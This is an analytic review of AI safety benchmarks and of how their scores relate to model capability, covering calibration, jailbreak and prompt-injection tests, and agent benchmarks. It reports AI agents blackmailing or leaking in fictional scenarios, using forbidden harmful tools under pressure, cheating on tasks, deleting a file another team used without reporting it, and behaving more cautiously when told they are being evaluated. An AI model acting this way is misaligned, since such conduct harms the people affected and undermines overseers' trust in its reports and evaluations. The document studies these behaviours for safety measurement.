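| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common misconceptions | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 0.78 |
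| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotypes | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Jailbreak resistance, three attacks | Does not comply with harmful requests | −0.62 to −0.79 | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.93 | −0.81 to −0.88 |
| ImageNet-A | Labels filtered photographs correctly | – | 0.98 (image classifiers) |

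Across the chat models, ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with the capability score about as strongly as MMLU did (0.83), even though MMLU was one of the twelve benchmarks that made up the score. MATH, also one of the twelve, had a correlation of only 0.62, so TruthfulQA ranked the models more like a typical capability test than MATH did.

The results on adversarial robustness depended on the kind of attack. Scores on ImageNet-A, whose filtering had produced the bend at ResNet-50, followed ordinary accuracy almost perfectly across 63 standard image classifiers. AdvGLUE, a language test, adds typos, rewordings and irrelevant sentences to questions from an older benchmark, GLUE. Its capabilities correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the GLUE questions without the attacks, so the attacks, which made the questions harder, did not make the test more distinct from capability.

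The jailbreak tests used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and three kinds of attack: prompts written by people, prompts written and refined by another language model, and text found by an optimisation algorithm. More capable chat models were no better at resisting any of the three. However, two of the correlations, −0.31 and −0.28, could be due to chance, so they do not establish that resistance gets worse either.

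The bias test BBQ is an example of how a benchmark can be misused. It has two versions. In the ambiguous version, a question about two people gives too little information to answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. The unambiguous version supplies the missing information, so it is closer to a reading test. BBQ's creators presented it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. The capabilities correlation was −0.37 for the ambiguous version and 0.77 for the unambiguous one. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the unambiguous version as a safety measure. A better score on that version may show only that a model reads more accurately.

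### Why one measure of calibration follows accuracy

Calibration is the clearest example of how capability can affect a safety measure, because the mathematics shows exactly where capability enters. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration helps people judge when to rely on a model.

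RMS calibration error directly measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It takes the gap between the two at each level of confidence, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes, which count as 1 or 0. Lower is better on both measures.

Let C be a model's confidence in its chosen answer and a(C) the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The Brier score for the chosen answers then splits into two terms:

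Brier = E[(a(C) − C)²] + E[a(C)·(1 − a(C))]

where E is the average over all answers. The left-hand term is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The right-hand term is the refinement term, which depends only on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Two invented models show the effect. Each gives all its answers with the same confidence.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
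|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 100% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident by 15 points, yet B has the better Brier score. B's higher accuracy lowers the refinement term by 0.11, while its overconfidence adds only 0.02 because the gap is squared (0.15² ≈ 0.02). When models differ widely in accuracy, the refinement term therefore tends to be what determines their Brier score ranking.

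Ren and colleagues found the predicted pattern. For calibration, they correlated each measure with accuracy on the same test instead of the composite capability score, and again reversed the measures so that higher meant better. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for chat models on MMLU and 0.985 for image classifiers on ImageNet, while the correlations for RMS calibration error were 0.20 and 0.15. The two measures were less clearly separated on other tests, where RMS calibration error in chat models had correlations of 0.48 (PIQA, on physical common sense) and 0.39 (MedQA, on medicine).

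The equation explains the result only approximately, because the researchers' Brier score covers every answer option, not just the chosen one. This matters for weak models. A model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence in each would score 0.19 on its chosen answers, which is better than model A. When the score is averaged over all four options, the guesser still gets 0.19, but model A gets 0.15 if it is calibrated and divides its remaining 40% confidence equally among the other three options.

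Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error over the Brier score. This drops the Brier score's refinement term, which removes most of the influence of accuracy but also removes useful information about confidence. For example, two perfectly calibrated models might both be right 75% of the time. One gives every answer with 75% confidence. The other gives half its answers with 100% confidence, all of them correct, and the rest with 50% confidence, half of them correct. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, but their refinement terms are 0.1875 and 0.125. Only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

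The Brier score is a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on one model, since accuracy then changes little or not at all. Temperature tuning, for example, rescales a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. In the conference version of the study, Ren and colleagues report that temperature tuning reduced the average RMS calibration error of chat models from 39% to 18% and helped weak and strong models roughly equally. This is differential progress, because the models became better calibrated without becoming more accurate.

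### Other reasons why capable models might score higher

The formula for the Brier score explains why it improves with accuracy. Most of the other benchmarks show only a correlation, which has several possible explanations. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising their study, a reader objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. If so, safety scores could rise with capability without capability causing the improvement.

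A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that safety scores have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and that the amount of safety training has a correlation of 0.9 with both. The correlation that remains after removing the influence of safety training is

(0.8 − 0.9·0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05

In this invented case, safety training accounts for the whole relation. Ren and colleagues had no measure of how much safety training each model had received, so they could not make this adjustment.

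One of the researchers accepted the point, replying that the correlations do not establish a causal link and depend on which models and capability benchmarks are included. The researcher defended them as a practical first step towards finding which safety problems will persist as models grow, and suggested that the method works best within a class of similarly trained models.

Results from base models partly answer the objection. Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests during chat training, which base models have not had, yet their scores still correlated with general capability at 0.70 on ETHICS and TruthfulQA and 0.91 on QuALITY. Safety training at the chat stage cannot explain these correlations, but better training data might, since newer base models may have learned from cleaner text. Sycophancy was also about equally correlated with capability in base and chat models, so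 chat training alone is unlikely to explain that correlation.

By contrast, the correlation between general capability and resistance to human-written jailbreak prompts was −0.79 in base models and −0.31 in chat models. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.20 in base models and 0.40 in chat models. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore depends on how the models were trained, and a new training method can change it. Someone could also deliberately lower the correlation by adding more safety-trained models to the sample.

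The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can depend heavily on which models are included. In their preprint, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −0.42 between image classifiers' ordinary accuracy and their resistance to projected gradient descent attacks, and take this as evidence that such attacks test something other than capability. That sample combined models trained against image changes ranging from tiny to large. In the conference version, they included only models adversarially trained against fairly large changes, and found a strong positive correlation.

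Differences in the strength of adversarial training probably explain the reversal. Stronger adversarial training tends to improve resistance and lower ordinary accuracy, so plotting weakly and strongly trained networks together produces a negative correlation. Among networks with similarly strong training, the more capable network does better on both tests. As in the earlier examples of Simpson's paradox, the combined result can't be applied to networks trained the same way, so the preprint's correlation of −0.42 is weak evidence about whether a more capable network would resist attacks better after the same training.

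The measure of capability also matters. In the conference version, the researchers repeated the analysis with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense.

| Benchmark | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AdvGLUE++, with stronger attacks | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.58 |

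AdvGLUE's correlation with capability is low by the researchers' standard if capability means mathematics, but fairly high if it means knowledge. The researchers also tested the method's sensitivity by leaving out one capability benchmark at a time. In that analysis, they measured how much the models' capability scores changed but did not report whether the safety correlations changed.

### A correlated property can still matter

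A benchmark may still measure a real safety property even if capability causes its scores to rise. Height and weight are closely related in children, but doctors still weigh them because a child who is light for their height may be ill. Similarly, a model that scores much lower on truthfulness than its capability predicts may have a problem that a capability test would miss. Ren and colleagues describe some safety benchmarks as cases of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. A high correlation is consistent with that mistake, but also with two different properties that usually improve together.

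In the conference version, Ren and colleagues similarly concede that a strong correlation with a meaningful safety measure is a good outcome, because scaling may largely solve the problem, and that measuring such properties is still useful for tracking risks. They add that some of these problems may improve with capability without going away. A rank correlation cannot show which ones, because it contains no information about the level of the scores. If ten models rank in the same order on capability and truthfulness, the correlation is 1, whether the best model answers 1% or 40% of the questions falsely.

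The correlation also doesn't measure how much the scores differ. Suppose ten models score between 90.0% and 90.9% on a safety test, with more capable models always scoring higher. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest would add less than a point, so a new method that added 5 points would stand out. For this reason, another reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argued that the slope of the relationship matters more than the correlation when the worry is safetywashing. One of the researchers largely agreed and explained that they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure for all benchmarks.

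The post also distinguishes benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, which the study is about, from diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. A high correlation with general capability is not a problem for diagnostic benchmarks.

GPQA shows that how a test is used matters as much as its scores. Ren and colleagues classify it under scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its creators hoped that experiments with its hard questions would help experts get truthful information from more capable systems. These experiments measure how often the human ends up with the right answer. The correlation of 0.78 is based on how often models answer correctly on their own, so it does not show that oversight methods tested on GPQA only improve capability, but it does show that a higher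 GPQA score is no evidence of better oversight. In the conference version, GPQA is one of the capability benchmarks.

Comparing a safety benchmark with capability is only part of testing its validity. It would also help to know whether the benchmark agrees with other measures of the same property. The results for machine ethics are not encouraging, since recognition of moral norms rose with capability (0.82) while resistance to sycophancy fell (−0.67). Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge and the sycophancy test measures behaviour, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring correlations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They call for using measurement theory to connect a benchmark with what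 it is supposed to measure, which a correlation with capability cannot do alone.

### Low and negative correlations

A low correlation may be a sign that a benchmark measures something distinct, or only that it measures badly. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear when the test is repeated, then

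observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.8, and capability is measured perfectly. If the safety test has a reliability of only 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which is at the edge of the range that Ren and colleagues call low. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) Using too few questions makes a test less reliable, so someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability just by keeping it short.

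The ETHICS results fit this explanation. In chat models, the benchmark's five parts had correlations with capability between 0.39 and 0.75, all lower than the 0.82 for the whole benchmark. Combining several noisy measures of related things tends to average out the noise and strengthen the correlation. On its own, the part on duties and obligations (0.39) would have counted as distinct from capability.

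A test can also be so easy that it barely distinguishes between models. On MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, most models scored near 100%, so its correlation of 0.47 comes from small differences near the top of the scale. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that a low correlation may reflect a flawed dataset or one too small to detect slight changes.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. When chat models answered TruthfulQA in their own words, the correlation with capability was 0.33 if the score counted only truth. A model can do well on that score by saying it has no comment. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. A developer could therefore report TruthfulQA as nearly independent of capability or closely tied to it, depending on whether evasive answers earn credit.

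The sign of WMDP's correlation with general capability depends on the scoring rule. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use it to check methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so Ren and colleagues gave models lower safety scores for answering more questions correctly. The correlation of −0.88 for biology therefore means that more capable models tended to answer more questions correctly. If correct answers raised the score instead, the correlation would be +0.88, higher than that of ETHICS. The biology correlation is stronger with the separate score for knowledge (−0.95) and weaker with the one for mathematics (−0.69).

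Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable does not improve its score. That is correct, but a developer can still improve the score by making the model worse at everything. A method that claims to remove dangerous knowledge therefore needs a capability check, as does one that claims to improve truthfulness, because a change in general capability could explain the better score in either case.

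A similar problem may affect the jailbreak results. An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it is too weak to give a useful answer. This could explain part of the strong negative correlation in base models, where refusal training plays little role. If so, the safety score partly reflects incompetence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the reverse effect, in which incompetence made models look less safe because a judge marked meaningless replies as unsafe.

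A negative correlation also need not last. The researchers write in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than among later ones. They thought it reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy. Capability would then help to solve one of their clearest examples of a persistent problem.

### Differences between the two versions of the paper

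The study exists as a preprint, which the researchers revised in December 2024, and as a paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The preprint uses 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, while the conference paper lists 22 models and 14 benchmarks. The table compares results for chat models.

| Benchmark | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.80 |
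| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | −0.53 | 0.55 |

The strong correlations hardly change, so the main finding about ETHICS and TruthfulQA does not depend on the version. The weaker correlations change more, and the one for ambiguous BBQ questions changes sign.

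The most serious discrepancy is in the results for MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that places models in text adventure games and records how often they seek power or behave unethically. The preprint reports that more capable models behaved worse, while the conference paper concludes that power-seeking and violations decrease as capability improves. The correlations in the two versions are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, which suggests that the researchers reversed the scores in only one version. Neither version explains the difference, so these figures are not good evidence for either conclusion.

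The two versions also disagree about calibration. The preprint includes the split of the Brier score and reports a correlation of 0.955 between the score and accuracy, with more capable models scoring better. The conference paper omits the split and describes a slight trend in the opposite direction, which it attributes to overconfidence in capable models. Even if that trend were real, it would not establish overconfidence, because the split shows that a Brier score can change without any change in calibration.

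The general argument also differs. The preprint treats a high correlation mainly as a warning that developers can present capability gains as safety gains. The abstract of the conference paper, by Ren and colleagues, argues instead that safety research should prioritize measures that are not highly correlated with scale, and does not mention this danger. The conference paper also more readily treats a high correlation as good news.

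The strongest claim in the preprint's conclusion is about alignment theory, by which Ren and colleagues mean the use of abstract arguments about AI risk to choose research topics. They argue that it is counterproductive as a guide because such arguments predict the measured correlations poorly. They list plausible arguments for and against work in several areas, then show that benchmarks within an area can have very different correlations. This is good evidence that arguments about a whole area are too coarse to predict the result for a particular benchmark. But they did not ask anyone to predict the correlations in advance, so the study does not measure how well theorists would have done. The conference paper's conclusion does not repeat the claim.

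## Recent audits of language models and agents

Ren and colleagues' correlations came from models that mostly answered questions. Many current models also work as agents, which use tools such as email, files and databases to carry out multi-step tasks, so their safety depends on what they do as well as what they say. Wang and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks for agents rank models in the same order, and whether any agreement remains after adjusting for capability.

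### Four benchmarks for agents

Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks with their official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as the agent. InjecAgent plants malicious instructions in the data the agent's tools return, and the score is the share of attacks that fail. AgentDojo also tests resistance to planted instructions, but the researchers had results for only five models, too few for a conclusion. AgentHarm has 44 harmful tasks, and a model's safety score is 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria it meets.

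The researchers measured capability by giving every model the same 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA instead of relying on developers' published scores.

Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three rankings had little in common. The table shows five of these models, with GPQA scores reported by their developers.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score | GPQA |
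|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 32% | 89% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79% | 94% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28% | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-Large | 50% | 81% | 24% | 44% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge result of all 18 models. Its limited capability may explain part of its AgentHarm score, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

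The same model's score on InjecAgent depends heavily on how invalid replies are counted. Of its 300 replies, 116 were valid, and the 32% in the table covers only those. The score would be 74% if every invalid reply counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. Across the models, the share of valid replies had a rank correlation of 0.55 with capability, so this scoring decision tends to affect weaker models more.

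### A constant answer that beats real models

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

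Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so a constant answer scores 0.5. The choice of measure also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. R-Judge scores had a correlation with MMLU of 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records labelled correctly. Specificity can also be gamed, since a program that always answers "safe" scores 100%. Wang and colleagues used specificity for most of their comparisons but repeated them with the other measures.

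### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of +0.02, and no other R-Judge measure showed a trade-off with AgentHarm safety. With only seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms.

Chance can easily produce the earlier figure. For two unrelated rankings of n models, the standard deviation of the rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for eighteen. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

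Eighteen models is still a small sample, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. The data therefore show only that the early evidence for a trade-off was weak, not that the two scores are unrelated.

### How to remove capability from two rankings

A partial rank correlation compares two measures by how far each model's rank on them differs from the rank its capability predicts. Suppose five models have the ranks below for capability, safety and task success, where 5 is best.

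| Model | Capability rank | Expected rank | Safety rank | Safety residual | Task rank | Task residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| B | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | −1.2 | 3 | +0.8 |
| C | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| D | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | +1.2 | 5 | +1.2 |
| E | 5 | 4.6 | 4 | −0.6 | 4 | −0.6 |

The safety and task ranks have a correlation of 0.7, so safer models seem to be better workers. But each also has a correlation of 0.8 with capability. The straight line that best predicts either rank from capability is therefore

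expected rank = 3 + 0.8 · (capability rank − 3)

The residual, the part of a rank that capability does not predict, is the actual rank minus the expected rank. Ranked from lowest to highest, the safety residuals give the order B, E, C, A, D, and the task residuals give C, E, A, B, D. The squared differences between these ranks add up to 14, so the partial rank correlation is 1 − 6·14/120 = 0.3. The remaining agreement comes mainly from D, which does better than expected on both measures, and E, which does worse on both.

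Wang and colleagues use this procedure. The formula given earlier for partial correlation does not rank the residuals again and would give 0.17 here. The difference matters less with more models. For the strongest result in their study, which covered 18 models, the two versions gave 0.75 and 0.74. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffled one set of residuals 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a correlation at least as strong.

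### What capability predicted and what it did not

The researchers compared capability and the safety scores with three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios. The third was resistance to 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreak prompts. The correlations below cover 19 to 21 models, and higher scores are always better or safer.

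| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, no adjustment | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks but did not behave better in the blackmail scenarios. The correlation between capability and better behavior in those scenarios was −0.44, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. There is stronger evidence that capability relates differently to the two outcomes. Among the 20 models with both results, its correlation was +0.60 with task completion and −0.41 with better behavior, and the interval for the difference (−1.48 to −0.49) excludes zero.

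Wang and colleagues later added 19 newer models to the blackmail test. The correlation with capability was +0.07 among the new models and −0.16 among all 40. The interval for the change includes zero, so newer models may not behave differently. The researchers expanded the sample after seeing the earlier result, so the larger sample is not an independent test of that result.

After adjustment, no safety score was clearly related to task success, but the study had low statistical power and could easily have missed a real relation. With 18 models, it had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The correlation had to be about 0.62 for an 80% chance of detection. Each model also took each test only once.

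The exception is AgentHarm, where safety had a correlation of +0.72 with jailbreak resistance. Shuffling the data almost never produced a correlation that strong (p = 0.0005), but the interval from resampling developers is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm result, and depending on what they would have scored, the correlation could be between 0.46 and 0.78. Models refusing everything is unlikely to explain the correlation, since AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (−0.01) with refusing harmless requests.

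Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree. The result supports treating AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, at least for models that can use its tools. It is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, because the same score had no clear relation to blackmail and leaking.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

R-Judge and AgentHarm test different behaviour, so their disagreement is unsurprising. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by stated subject, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose required answer format distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

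The average correlation between benchmarks on the same subject was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models do not explain it. Pairs of benchmarks on refusal, on bias or on detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero.

A knowledge test agreed with a reasoning test about as well as with another knowledge test, which suggests that general capability produces much of the agreement between capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability. If they had, two knowledge tests might have agreed no better than two bias tests, so the results do not show that the capability benchmarks are better designed.

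They also found that benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more closely related to capability than to other safety subjects, with a difference in average strength of only 0.04. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models scored as less safe.

The evidence is better for BBQ, the bias test discussed earlier. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, an unbiased model that reasons badly may give the same stereotyped answer as a biased one. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they released GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026.

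The scoring method mattered more than the subject. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, the coefficient was 0.53 for whether both or neither used a language model as the grader, and −0.06 for whether they shared a subject. Likewise, a benchmark's racial-bias score agreed far better with its own gender-bias score than with another benchmark's racial-bias score. Even after scores are adjusted for capability, two safety benchmarks may therefore agree because they grade answers in the same way.

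### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for a few common tendencies that could explain how models score on eight benchmarks. If safety were a single property, one tendency would be enough. They tested 192 models and used the 134 with complete scores for this analysis.

Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. The probability that model m gives the safe answer to question j is

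P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

where θₘ is the model's level on the trait, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with b = 0 and a = 1. If a = 3, the chance is 95%, so that question separates it more sharply from a model with θ = 0, which has a 50% chance on both.

The researchers estimated θ separately for each benchmark and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They preferred three factors, though one of their checks supported two. The last column of the table shows how each benchmark's answers were graded.

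| Factor | Benchmarks | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard is reversed because it rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict, with an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. If most of the benchmarks in an average safety score reward refusal, a developer can therefore raise the score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

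The three factors also match the three styles of grading exactly. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, so by subject it belongs with HarmBench, not TruthfulQA. Grading strongly affected the results in the 56-benchmark study, so some of what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call truthfulness and contextual harm may come from the graders. They describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated properties.

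The analysis also has no separate measure of capability. In 2024, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, depending on the format and scoring rule. The truthfulness factor may therefore partly measure capability. That would also fit the factor's near-zero correlation (0.01) with refusal strictness.

Another experiment in the study shows that a safety score can rise without any improvement in capability or everyday behaviour. The researchers used a hidden instruction to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, this raised the safety score θ by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84% on a question with a = 1. A capability-matched comparison would count this increase as a safety gain. Comparing the new θ with the model's earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs, but this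 check requires a trustworthy earlier result.

### Giving every model the same dangerous option

Researchers can also design a test so that capability should not affect the outcome. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a harmful tool, either of which could supposedly complete the task. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a closer deadline or a larger financial loss. A model's propensity score is the share of scenarios in which it ever used the harmful tool.

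The average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%. When asked directly, models said in more than 99% of scenarios that the harmful tool was not allowed, so a test of whether they know the rule would hardly have distinguished them.

Wording also had a large effect. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even with the same warnings. Capability cannot explain this difference, because the model was the same in both conditions.

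Sehwag and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Across 12 models, they found a correlation of about 0.10, but they describe it in one place as a correlation with risky choices and in another as a correlation with safety, so its direction is unclear. The relation was weak in this sample either way, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.6, which is too wide to support their conclusion that capability is largely decoupled from propensity.

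The design may not completely remove the effect of capability either. An agent has to collect information before it can call the safe tool correctly, whereas the harmful tool needs no input, so a weak agent may find the harmful tool easier to use. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5%, compared with 55.4% for the 70B version. In the scenarios where it failed, however, the smaller model had tried the safe tool an average of 4.3 times, so it had not simply overlooked that tool.

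### Differences between developers

Models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, three models had nearly equal scores, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on this test and over half on the jailbreak test. Those estimates cover seven developers with at least three models each.

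The relation between capability and safety also varied when measured within each developer's models. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, more capable models tended to do better on both tests, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. Among Mistral's four models, the more capable a model was, the worse it did at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Four models would fall in that order by chance once in 24 times, so a single developer's result is weak evidence. Averaged over six developers, the within-developer correlations were −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks. As in the earlier examples of Simpson's paradox, a correlation across all developers may not describe what happens when one company builds a more capable model.

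Safety training could plausibly explain these differences, since developers choose which behaviour to train against and how much. But they also build their models with different data and methods, and two models with equal knowledge may differ in their skill as agents. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model with and without it, as in the controlled reruns of image classifiers.

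PropensityBench shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. Its three Gemini models scored between 68.0% and 79.0%, and its four OpenAI models between 10.5% and 46.1%, but its two Qwen models scored 22.9% and 75.2%. Gemini and OpenAI models also helped write the scenarios, which could have affected their results. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports consistently low risk for the GPT and Claude families over a year. It also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

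Tests of the newest models also show large gaps. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a benchmark of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

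The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer alone cannot explain the results, since Gemini 4 Neon had a much lower rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google developed both.

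These rates are not adjusted for capability. A more capable agent may have less need to cheat because it can do the task honestly, but it may also be better at finding loopholes. Comparing the rates with the agents' success rates on the same tasks would help separate these effects.

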